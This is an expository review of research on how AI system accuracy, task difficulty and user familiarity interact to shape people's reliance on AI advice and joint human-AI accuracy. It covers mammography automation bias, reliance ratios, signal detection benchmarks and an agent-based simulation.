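# How system accuracy, task difficulty and user familiarity combine to shape reliance on AI and joint performance

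## The three variables and how reliance is measured

When people get advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system on a decision, they must judge each time whether to follow it. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study how well people make that judgement and how it affects the accuracy of the final decision. Three variables recur in this work: how accurate the system is, how difficult the task is, and how familiar the person is with the task, the system and AI in general. They are awkward to study separately because each tends to change the effects of the others.

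*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a mammogram that looked doubtful but was confirmed normal by three years of follow-up. When ten mammography readers examined it alone, six marked a suspicious area. Six weeks later they examined it again with a commercial AI tool, which outlined three areas and scored their suspicion of malignancy at 35%, 35% and 10%. Only two of the ten then raised a false alarm. Strictly speaking, the prompts were wrong, since there was nothing to find, but the readers did better with them, perhaps because they took a score of 35% as reassurance. How a reader should respond to such a prompt depends on all three variables: how often the tool is right about similar scans, how likely the reader is to go wrong alone (six in ten did), and what the reader knows about mammograms, the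 tool's typical errors and AI.

### Accuracy, difficulty and familiarity

System accuracy is the share of cases the AI gets right, so it depends heavily on which cases are used. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that the mammogram came from. The researchers chose 60 scans so that the tool was wrong on 28 of them, missing 14 cancers and flagging 14 normal scans. Its accuracy on those 60 was therefore 53%, which cannot be used to estimate how accurate it would be in ordinary screening.

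Users rarely know a system's actual accuracy. A developer or experimenter may give them a figure, called stated accuracy, and they may form their own impression from the cases they have seen, called observed accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments with laypeople and found that both affect trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy can change with observed accuracy. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies can make stated accuracy easier to understand, but that understanding it better does not necessarily improve reliance or team performance.

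People can only observe a system's accuracy if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In one experiment, the chatbot argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, or for the wrong answer on all four. It always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth, which the participant had confidently got right beforehand. Participants who learned the correct answer after every conversation gave in on the fifth question 67% of the time if the chatbot had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference well within chance.

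Task difficulty means how likely an unaided person is to get an item wrong, which can differ from how difficult the item is for the AI. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and AI models on questions about images, all eleven strong models correctly answered 18 items that at most half of the people got right. Of the 518 items that at least 85% of people got right, only 261 were solved by all eleven models, though only two were missed by nine or more. Some items are hard for both people and AI. Readers working alone cleared only 21% of the normal mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged.

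Perceived difficulty is how hard a person thinks an item is. When Jones and colleagues tried out their two-option questions on 90 students, the students got 47% right, slightly below chance, but reported an average confidence of 64%. People who overestimate their performance in this way will underestimate their need for advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) treats this as an illusion of competence that can hinder good use of AI advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which people who overestimated their abilities tended to rely too little on the AI when their own answers were wrong.

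Familiarity similarly has three parts: task expertise, system familiarity and AI familiarity. Task expertise is knowledge of the task itself, system familiarity is experience with the particular tool and its pattern of errors, and AI familiarity is general knowledge of and experience with AI. The most direct measure of task expertise is unaided accuracy, meaning how often the person is right without the AI. Years of experience are a rougher proxy. The ten mammography readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but this doesn't show how familiar they were with the system or with AI, since a radiologist can have a great deal of task expertise and very little of the other two.

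System familiarity can help users recognise only some errors, because others have no pattern to learn. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones. If all the AI's errors were random, users would do best to always follow it if it were more accurate than they are, and never if it were less accurate. Judging each piece of advice separately can improve on this policy only if some errors are systematic.

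### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and trust

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, define automation bias as "the propensity for humans to favor suggestions from automated decision-making systems". It is a bias because the automated output replaces the person's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, as when a mammogram reader calls back a healthy woman because the AI outlined a harmless shadow. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses something because the system missed it too.

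The mammography study points to errors of omission. On cancers the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Taib and colleagues found no matching effect from false prompts, as readers cleared more of the normal scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21% to 39%. But every reader did the AI round second, and both changes amount to marking less in that round. Some of the drop on missed cancers could come from a general reluctance to mark anything, so its size is probably not a clean measure of deference to the AI.

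Over-reliance means following wrong advice, whatever the reason. A person can check carefully, find the AI's argument convincing and still end up wrong, and it would be odd to attribute that to automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, means giving a computer's advice less weight than its record warrants. When the advice is right, the result is under-reliance, in which the person rejects it and keeps a wrong answer. Researchers have also documented algorithm appreciation, which means giving a computer's advice too much weight. Jones and colleagues present aversion and appreciation as findings from different circumstances, so neither describes how people treat computers in general.

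Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. A person relies on the AI when their final decision follows from its advice, whatever they feel about it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts the bank's adviser but still concludes that taking the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice because they think it is mistaken.

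In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a questionnaire about trust and reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chatbot and graphical decision aids for industrial tasks, uses another measure, intended reliance, which is a person's stated willingness to depend on the system for later decisions. Intended reliance is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it is still self-reported.

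### Four outcomes and two ratios

To measure reliance from behaviour, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the AI. Usually, the person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure. If only the person or only the AI is right at first, four outcomes are possible.

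| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the AI | Correct AI reliance (CAIR) |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (ISR), or under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance (CSR) |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the AI | Over-reliance (OR) |

Schemmer and colleagues turn the counts into two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

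RAIR = CAIR / (CAIR + ISR)

RSR = CSR / (CSR + OR)

RAIR measures how often people accept correct advice when their own initial answer was wrong. RSR measures how often they reject wrong advice when their initial answer was right. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who relies on the AI appropriately, following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, would score 1 on both.

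The ratios need to be read together, as the experiment that introduced them shows. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a classifier that was 86% accurate in general. They chose the 16 reviews so that the classifier was right on half of them. Among participants who saw the advice without any explanation, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. The researchers read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems generous. An RSR of 72% means that people gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they accepted correct advice (30%). That looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than an ability to tell good advice from bad. Joint accuracy, how often the final decision was right, was 54%, against 55.5% for the same people alone, which fits this reading. The experiment therefore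 did not show complementarity, which requires joint accuracy above that of both the person and the AI.

Participants who also saw which words had influenced the classifier did somewhat better. Their RAIR was 39% and their RSR 69%, which means they followed correct advice somewhat more often than wrong advice. Their average trust in the AI was nearly the same as the other group's, at 4.40 versus 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

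Cases where the person and the AI initially agree don't enter either ratio. If a reader thinks a scan is normal, the AI agrees, and the reader keeps that answer, the record is the same whether the reader weighed the advice or never looked at it. von Felten and colleagues therefore exclude such cases. A simple count of agreement can greatly overstate reliance. If a person and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, make their mistakes independently, and never communicate, they will still agree on 68% of the questions (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). *Knowing About Knowing* therefore separates the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's, from the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. In the example, the switch fraction is zero.

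Because the ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agree, they miss the wrong final decisions that usually follow when both start from the same wrong answer. RAIR also counts only items the person first got wrong, and RSR only items the person first got right, so there may be very few cases for calculating RAIR on easy items and very few for RSR on hard ones. Comparing the ratios across levels of difficulty therefore partly means comparing different selections of items.

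Many real tools show their advice from the start, so there is no first decision to record. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) analyses this arrangement, in which a person can only adhere to a recommendation or override it. Over-reliance then includes every wrong recommendation the person adheres to, even when they would have made the same mistake alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using a control group that sees no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case and only 10% of the advised group do, disagreement has fallen by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. This estimate applies to the group and does not show which individuals changed their minds. Researchers still dispute which of these measures studies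 should use.

### When one variable changes the effect of another

An interaction effect occurs when the size or direction of one variable's effect depends on the level of another. The simplest way to look for one is with a two-by-two table. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues varied whether the advice came from a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot) or another participant, and whether the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions or only two. Participants learned the correct answer each time. The table gives the share who accepted the adviser's answer on the final question.

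| Adviser | Right on half before | Right on all before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| Human | 45% | 51% | 6 points |

A good record increased reliance on the LLM by 35 percentage points and reliance on the human by 6. The difference between these two effects is the interaction, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The row averages alone would have shown that people relied more on LLMs than on other people, but not that most of this difference depended on the record.

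Interactions have an awkward property, which is that they can depend on the scale. Take an invented example. Suppose that people follow wrong advice more often when the AI has a better reputation, by these amounts:

| Items | Weaker reputation | Better reputation | Rise in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 6% | 4 | about 3.1 |
| Hard | 40% | 50% | 10 | 1.5 |

In percentage points, the reputation does more harm on hard items, where it adds 10 points, than on easy ones, where it adds 4. But it has a larger effect on easy items when measured in odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds roughly triple on easy items, from 2/98 to 6/94, and rise by half on hard items, from 40/60 to 50/50. Both calculations are correct. A hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect should use percentage points, which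 give 100 more for every thousand wrong suggestions on hard items and 40 more on easy ones. Odds make it easier to compare influences across very different starting rates because they allow for floors and ceilings, such as the fact that a rate that starts at 2% can't fall by ten points.

Published studies report reliance both as percentages and as odds. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The interval includes 1, which would mean no change. The statistical models behind such figures usually test interactions in the logarithm of the odds, so a paper can report no interaction when the gaps between its percentages are rather different, or report one when the gaps are similar. Some interactions appear on any scale, especially those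 in which an effect reverses direction. The result for LLM and human advisers doesn't reverse, but it holds on both scales. Calculated from the percentages, a perfect record multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 7.4 for the LLM and by 1.3 for the human.

An effect that is statistically significant in one group but not in another does not by itself establish that the effect differs between the groups. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher RAIR than explanations that pointed to features of the case among high-ability participants, but not among low-ability ones. The improvement was weak, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.6% to 28.6%. An estimate this imprecise is compatible with a similar, undetected effect in the low-ability group. To establish that ability changes the effect of the explanations,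 researchers have to test the difference between the two effects directly, as Jones and colleagues did with their advisers.

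## What formal models predict when the variables combine

Some interactions between accuracy, difficulty and familiarity follow from arithmetic, before anyone runs an experiment. On a task with two options, a person who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so joint accuracy (J) depends on only three rates:

J = a·f_c + (1 − a)(1 − f_w)

Here, a is system accuracy, and f_c and f_w are the shares of correct and wrong advice, respectively, that the person follows. A person "follows" advice whenever their final answer matches it, even if they would have given that answer anyway.

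To find out what the AI contributed, subtract unaided accuracy (U). People are often better on the items the AI gets right than on those it gets wrong, so this also needs two rates: u_c for how often the person is right alone on the AI's correct items, and u_w for the same thing on its wrong ones. The difference is:

J − U = a(f_c − u_c) − (1 − a)(f_w − (1 − u_w))

The expression subtracts the errors the AI causes from the errors it repairs. The term 1 − u_w is how often the person would have given the AI's wrong answer without help, so only wrong answers beyond that level count as caused by the AI.

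Consider an invented example with a novice and an expert.

| | Right alone when AI is right (u_c) | Right alone when AI is wrong (u_w) | Follows correct advice (f_c) | Follows wrong advice (f_w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| Expert | 90% | 80% | 97% | 45% |

The formula gives these results for an AI that is right on 80% of items and for one that is right on 60%:

| System accuracy | Person | Alone | With AI | Change in points |
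|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Novice | 58% | 80% | +22 |
| 80% | Expert | 88% | 88.6% | +0.6 |
| 60% | Novice | 56% | 65% | +9 |
| 60% | Expert | 86% | 80.2% | −5.8 |

The expert's result changes sign because correct advice is mostly redundant for someone who is usually right already. For every 100 items the AI gets right, it corrects 35 of the novice's errors but only 7 of the expert's. For every 100 it gets wrong, it causes 30 errors for the novice and 25 for the expert. An AI that is 80% accurate gives four correct answers for each wrong one, which is just enough for the expert to avoid more errors than the AI causes. At 60% accuracy it gives only one and a half, which is far too few. The expert breaks even at a system accuracy of about 78%, and the novice at about 46%. A single cut-off for useful automation, such as the 70–75% reliability some researchers have proposed, can therefore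 only be an average over people and tasks.

The expert resists wrong advice far better than the novice, but only the expert ends up worse off. Measuring over-reliance alone would have suggested that the novice was the one at risk.

The example keeps the follow rates fixed as the AI gets worse, which is probably too pessimistic, since an expert who noticed the decline would become more careful. With the 60% system, the expert would break even by following 30.5% of wrong advice instead of 45%, if they still followed 97% of correct advice. That would be hard, because general caution lowers both rates.

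The formula accounts for all three variables. Difficulty and task expertise enter through unaided accuracy, and difficulty also lowers system accuracy if the same items are hard for the AI. System familiarity should help by widening the gap between f_c and f_w.

### When people can't tell good advice from bad

Schoeffer and colleagues model a person who follows correct and wrong advice at the same rate, A. If the AI's accuracy is a, the expected joint accuracy is A·a + (1 − A)(1 − a). For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and the person follows 70% of its advice, the expected joint accuracy is 58%. For any AI that is better than chance, joint accuracy rises steadily with A and reaches the AI's own accuracy only when the person follows all of its advice. A person who can't tell good advice from bad therefore can't be expected to improve on the AI.

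Measuring only how often people follow advice will miss this. With the same AI, people who follow 70% of its advice could have a joint accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. Measuring only accuracy can also mislead. An explanation that persuades people to follow 70% of the advice instead of 30% raises expected accuracy from 42% to 58%, even if it teaches them nothing about when the AI is wrong.

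Schoeffer and colleagues also show that the more accurate an AI is, the more of its advice a person must follow to beat it. If the AI's accuracy is a, that share must exceed 2a − 1, which is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Only a tenth of the more accurate AI's advice is wrong, so anyone who overrides more than a fifth of it must reject more correct answers than wrong ones, however good their judgement is. Experts who override a weaker system often enough to improve its results can therefore make a stronger system's results worse by overriding it at the same rate.

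Considering advice also takes time, which the formula for J omits. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), an analysis that dates from the era of expert systems, includes this time. In its example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the person 60%. The person accepts a random half of the advice. Considering the other half leaves less time to solve those problems, and the person's accuracy on them falls to 40%. Joint accuracy is 55%, so the person would have done better to accept all the advice or ignore all of it.

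If the person accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, joint accuracy rises to 66%, which is higher than the person's accuracy alone but still lower than the aid's. Being able to predict one's own success can help more. Lehner and colleagues describe someone who decides whether to use the aid before looking at it, and who predicts their own success correctly 70% of the time. That person reaches 74%, above both the aid and their unaided accuracy, without knowing anything about the aid's errors. The calculation assumes that this self-assessment takes no time and that the person has a degree of self-knowledge that people who overestimate their own performance would lack.

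### The signal detection benchmark

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, provides a benchmark for how accurate a person and an AI could be together, which follow rates don't show. Its measure of how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart is d′ (d-prime), the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in standard deviations. If both kinds are equally common and the judge favours neither, a d′ of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy (guessing), 1 to 69%, 2 to 84% and 3 to 93%.

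Suppose that a person and an AI each get a noisy reading of the same case, and that their noise is independent. The best way to combine the readings is to weight each by its d′ and add them up. The weighted sum separates the two kinds of case by d′human² + d′AI², while the standard deviation of its noise is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives the benchmark, which Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use as their starting point:

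d′joint = √(d′human² + d′AI²)

The next table applies it to three people who each work with an AI that has a d′ of 2 and is therefore right 84.1% of the time.

| Person's d′ | Person alone | Best possible together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 86.8% | 17.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 3 | 93.3% | 96.4% | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |

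Weaker judges have more to gain from the AI, but complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone, is easiest to achieve when the two are equally accurate. A novice with a strong AI will improve a great deal but add almost nothing to the AI's own performance. That improvement is what matters to a hospital deciding whether to give its trainees a tool, but if the hospital is deciding whether to keep a person in the process, the relevant measure is the gain over the AI alone.

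*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* gives some support to the prediction about weaker judges. Certified screeners had an average d′ of 2.31, and novices had 1.32. A diagnostic aid significantly improved the novices' detection but made no detectable difference to the screeners'. The difference between the two effects fell just short of significance (p = 0.060), so the evidence is suggestive at best.

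The benchmark assumes that the AI passes on its full reading, but many tools give only a yes or a no, and a yes could reflect overwhelming evidence or a marginal call. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid with a d′ of 1 each could reach a joint d′ of about 1.3 with yes-or-no advice, compared with 1.41 under the full benchmark. They approximate the joint d′ for such aids as √(d′human² + d′AI² − 0.3·d′human·d′AI). To reach this level, the person should require less evidence of their own to answer yes when the aid gives a yes, and more when it gives a no. The size of this shift should depend on the aid's reliability, not the person's skill.

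Meyer and Kuchar then vary the size of that shift, which they treat as the person's trust in the aid. Joint performance can fall below the person's own level if they trust a weak aid too much, and it falls below the aid's level if they trust a strong aid too little. When the person and the aid are about equally good, misplaced trust wastes the potential gain from combining them, but together they still do no worse than either would alone. Calibrating trust therefore matters most when their abilities are unequal, which is also when combining them offers the least potential gain.

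### Why shared errors reduce the gain

The assumption of independent noise is the weakest part of the benchmark. A blurred image or a misleading detail can fool a person and an AI alike, and on such items neither can correct the other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, extend the analysis to correlated judgements. In terms of d′, their expression becomes:

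d′joint = √[(d′human² + d′AI² − 2ρ·d′human·d′AI) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two judges' noise, and when ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the simpler one. For a person and an AI who each have a d′ of 2, the best possible gain falls from 8.0 points at ρ = 0 to 4.3 at ρ = 0.4 and 2.0 at ρ = 0.7.

Those values of ρ are realistic. Steyvers and colleagues collected human and machine classifications of 4,800 images with varying amounts of added visual noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. This is a good argument for pairing people with machines, since a different kind of judge adds more new information. However, the machines were older image classifiers, and the correlation may well differ for current systems and other tasks.

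However, more correlation can raise joint accuracy when one judge is much better than the other. Steyvers and colleagues show that it lowers accuracy only while ρ is smaller than the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. Above that ratio, more correlation helps because the weaker judge's reading is mostly useful as a measurement of the noise both judges share, which an ideal combiner can subtract. The statistical model Steyvers and colleagues used to combine the judgements can do this, but a person looking at a screen of AI advice almost certainly can't.

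Lehner and colleagues estimate the effect of shared errors by supposing that the person solves only problems that the aid also solves. They report that joint accuracy barely changes, at 67%. Their comparison is misleading because it assumes the person is right 60% of the time after rejecting advice in one calculation and 40% in the other. If the figure is 60% in both, shared errors reduce joint accuracy from 74% to 67%, below the aid's own 70%. Shared errors can therefore remove the whole benefit of including a person who is fairly good at spotting bad advice.

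### How people compare with the benchmark

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come. Their participants judged whether images of random orange and blue dots, split 52 to 48, contained more orange or more blue. On half of the test trials, an aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer first. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and learned after each trial whether their own answer was correct. The researchers generated the aid's errors independently of the participants', so the simple benchmark applies.

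In the first of three experiments, participants were right on about 84% of trials alone and 90% with the aid. They would have reached 93% by copying the aid every time, and about 96% by ideally combining its judgments with their own. Across the three experiments, the aid raised d′ by 0.48 to 0.58, roughly a third of the possible improvement. Participants in two of the experiments also saw a number for how strong the aid's evidence was, but they did no better than those who saw only "orange" or "blue".

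Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven possible strategies. The closest match for accuracy was probability matching, in which a person defers to the aid at a rate equal to its reliability, here 93%. Someone who is less accurate than the aid and can't tell when it is wrong would do better to always defer. Participants probably weren't using probability matching, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than that strategy predicts. The match therefore shows how much accuracy they lost but is little evidence of how they made their decisions.

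*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty among 127 participants. People performed below the best possible level in every condition. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they should have relied on the aid most. The study attributes the shortfall to people not increasing their reliance enough as the aid gets better or the task gets harder.

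This and the evidence of automation bias can have a common cause, although they may seem contradictory. Meyer and Kuchar cite many detection experiments in which people adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but by too little. Someone whose willingness to follow advice barely changes with its quality will follow an excellent system too rarely and a poor one too often, so the same tendency would appear as under-reliance in some experiments and over-reliance in others.

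### The theory of technology dominance

The models so far take people's follow rates as given. Arnold and Sutton's theory of technology dominance (1998), which comes from research on accounting and information systems, tries to predict them. It names four influences on whether someone relies on a decision aid: task experience, task complexity, familiarity with the aid, and cognitive fit, meaning how well the aid's way of working through a problem matches the user's own. TheorizeIt, a reference site for information-systems theories, lists the propositions about reliance:

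- Among people with low to moderate experience, reliance falls as experience rises.
- Reliance rises with task complexity.
- When experience and perceived complexity are both high, reliance rises with familiarity with the aid.
- When experience and perceived complexity are both high, reliance rises with cognitive fit.

The last two are predictions of interaction effects. A veteran auditor with a routine file has little reason to consult an aid, even if they know it well. The theory predicts that the same auditor will rely on an aid for a difficult file if the aid is familiar and reasons in a way they recognise. Novices should rely on the aid much more readily. The theory therefore allows for heavy reliance by both novices and veterans, but for different reasons.

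It leaves the aid's accuracy out of its four influences, which is a large gap for this report's purposes. The propositions predict how much people will rely on an aid, but not whether they have good reason to.

The prediction about experience has some recent support. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. Those with more professional experience moved less towards the AI's estimates. The sample is small. The theory's proposition is also about people with low to moderate experience, so the study tests its general direction more than its exact wording.

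The theory's prediction about task complexity has held up less well. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked people to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid that gave the right direction 87.5% of the time. They expected people to rely on the aid more on harder problems, but people relied on it less. They suggest this was because the aid also made more errors on those problems, which reduced people's trust in it. Difficulty thus increases the need for help but can also make the help visibly worse, and the theory includes only the first effect. Its prediction might still hold for tasks that are hard for people but easy for the aid, or where users never see the aid's mistakes.

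Williams tested the theory in the field for a doctoral dissertation, using more than 4,900 transactions from an organisation with an intelligent decision aid. People relied less on the aid when its software agent was more complex, and this complexity also changed the role of task experience. The finding adds to the theory but does not settle its proposition about complex tasks, because the complexity was in the tool rather than the task. *Lessons From The Literature On The Theory Of Technology Dominance* reviews earlier tests and proposes further influences, including the user's confidence, initial trust, trust built up with use, and explanations from the aid.

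Reliance may lead to "dominance", in which the aid rather than the user controls the decision and the user's own skills may decay. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, revised the theory to explain how and why such effects occur. They argue that advances in technology design have made some of the weaknesses worse and eroded some of the benefits. If they are right about the loss of skill, years of reliance can lower unaided accuracy, so it isn't a fixed input to the formula for J.

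### A simulation of reliance over time

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, August 2026) models how reliance develops as people gain experience with an AI. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simulated decision-makers follow simple rules. Each run has 400 agents and 100 steps, and at each step every agent gets a task and goes through the same sequence.

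The agent starts with a belief about how often the AI's answers are correct, partly correct or wrong, worth 1, ½ and 0 points respectively. Its trust is the score it expects from the AI. It then compares three actions:

| Action | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|
| Solve alone | Own chance of success, minus the effort of solving |
| Accept the AI's answer | Trust, minus the cost of using the AI |
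| Verify the AI's answer | Expected score after checking, minus the costs of using the AI and of checking |

Checking can improve a partly correct answer. If it exposes a wrong one, the agent relies on its own ability instead. On harder tasks, the agent is less likely to succeed alone, errors are harder to spot, and both solving and checking take more effort. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value. It is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one whose value is 0.1 lower.

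After acting, the agent updates its belief. If it verified the answer, it learns whether the answer was correct, partly correct or wrong, and gives that evidence full weight. If it accepted the answer without checking, it gets a weaker, optimistic signal, so some errors register as better answers than they were. Agents that stop checking therefore lose the information that would lead them to start again.

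Biswas ran the model with high- and low-quality AI on easy and hard tasks. Over-reliance here is the shortfall in the AI's score when an agent accepts its answer unchecked, and zero for any other action, averaged across all actions. Regret is how much less value an agent gets than an oracle, a decision-maker that knows the true expected value of each action.

| AI quality | Tasks | Over-reliance | Regret | Relied on self when that was better |
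|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Easy | 0.032 | 0.148 | 13.9% |
| High | Hard | 0.119 | 0.441 | 4.5% |
| Low | Easy | 0.071 | 0.061 | 28.5% |
| Low | Hard | 0.280 | 0.167 | 26.4% |

Poor AI on hard tasks produces the most over-reliance (0.280) because there are more wrong answers to accept. Its regret is moderate because the agents would also have done badly alone, so even the oracle's best option is not very good. Good AI on hard tasks produces far fewer accepted errors but the highest regret (0.441). Biswas attributes this regret to agents learning to defer almost completely, so that they use their own judgement in only 4.5% of the cases where they would have done better alone.

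That explains the direction better than the size. Agents expected a score of about 0.83 from the good AI on hard tasks. If that was roughly accurate, accepting its answer could fall short of a perfect result by only about 0.17, plus the model's penalty for using the AI. A regret of 0.441 is hard to explain unless that penalty is large. The ranking of the four conditions is more informative than this number, but even the ranking for regret deserves some caution.

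The over-reliance figures show an interaction between AI quality and task difficulty in absolute terms, but little in relative terms. Replacing poor AI with good AI lowers over-reliance by 0.039 on easy tasks and 0.161 on hard ones, but cuts the rate by slightly more than half in both cases.

Agents' beliefs also don't distinguish between easier and harder items. An agent can therefore learn from experience how much to trust the AI overall, but not which kinds of task the AI tends to fail on. Knowing this pattern of errors is the part of system familiarity that would help the agent most with each decision.

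In another version of the model, agents see what their neighbours do. Learning from neighbours' experiences makes agents' trust more alike but leaves average over-reliance about the same. Over-reliance rises when seeing others accept answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive. At the strongest setting of this influence, agents verify 0.2% of decisions instead of 29%, and over-reliance rises from 0.30 to 0.52.

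Biswas then tried some remedies at a moderate setting, where over-reliance was 0.49 and agents checked 4% of decisions. Making other agents' checking strongly visible raised that share to nearly 100%. Making checking easier raised it only to 12% and did not lower regret. Biswas presents these results as hypotheses for experiments with people, because the effect sizes depend on model settings that don't come from observed behaviour.

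## Laboratory experiments that vary system accuracy and task difficulty

Hard problems give people a reason to rely on an aid, sometimes even when they would do better alone. But the aid may also make more errors on these problems, which is a reason to trust it less.

### Whether people rely more on an aid when a task is hard

Perceived difficulty alone can increase reliance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people used the aid more when the researchers labelled a task as difficult, whatever its actual difficulty. When the "difficult" tasks also carried a higher reward, people relied more on themselves.

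The two effects competed in the collision-avoidance study by Pharmer and colleagues. Its second experiment tested difficulty by having 56 students decide whether to turn left or right to avoid another ship. The aid was right on 24 of 32 turns (75%), compared with 87.5% in the first experiment. A problem counted as harder if the ships would pass closer together without a turn, because this makes it less obvious which turn is safer. The researchers made the aid err more often on hard problems, as they expected a real aid would.

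| Difficulty | Aid's errors | Followed the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 of 9 | 80.6% |
| Medium | 3 of 11 | 73.4% |
| Hard | 5 of 12 | 64.3% |

People followed the aid less as the problems got harder. The researchers suggest that people learned the aid was less reliable on hard problems and trusted it less there. They could have learned this from the score they saw after every problem.

Some of the fall can be explained more simply by the larger share of wrong advice on harder problems, since participants followed 75.3% of correct advice and 56.6% of wrong advice. If they had followed 80.6% of correct advice and 56.6% of wrong advice at every level of difficulty, compliance would have been 74.1% on medium problems and 70.6% on hard ones. This accounts for nearly all of the drop from easy to medium problems, and for about 10 of the 16 percentage points between easy and hard. Lower trust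 could explain the other six, but participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show that it fell on hard problems in particular. Pharmer and colleagues also suggest that participants may have been overconfident in their own judgement on these problems.

Half of the participants also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation, but this made no detectable difference to how often they followed the aid's advice. The displayed confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's actual accuracy was 58% on hard problems and 100% on easy ones.

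A different group, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that people followed wrong advice much more often on hard items. They had 200 people read short biographies and pick each person's profession from five options, with an AI's suggestion on screen from the start. The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. Participants also labelled some biographies without the AI, and the researchers used these answers to score difficulty:

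d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here, a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies scored between 0.1 and 0.66. The odds of agreeing with the AI's wrong answer rose by about 90% for each 0.1 increase in the score. This corresponds to odds 581 times as high at a score of 1 as at 0, though no biography scored at either extreme.

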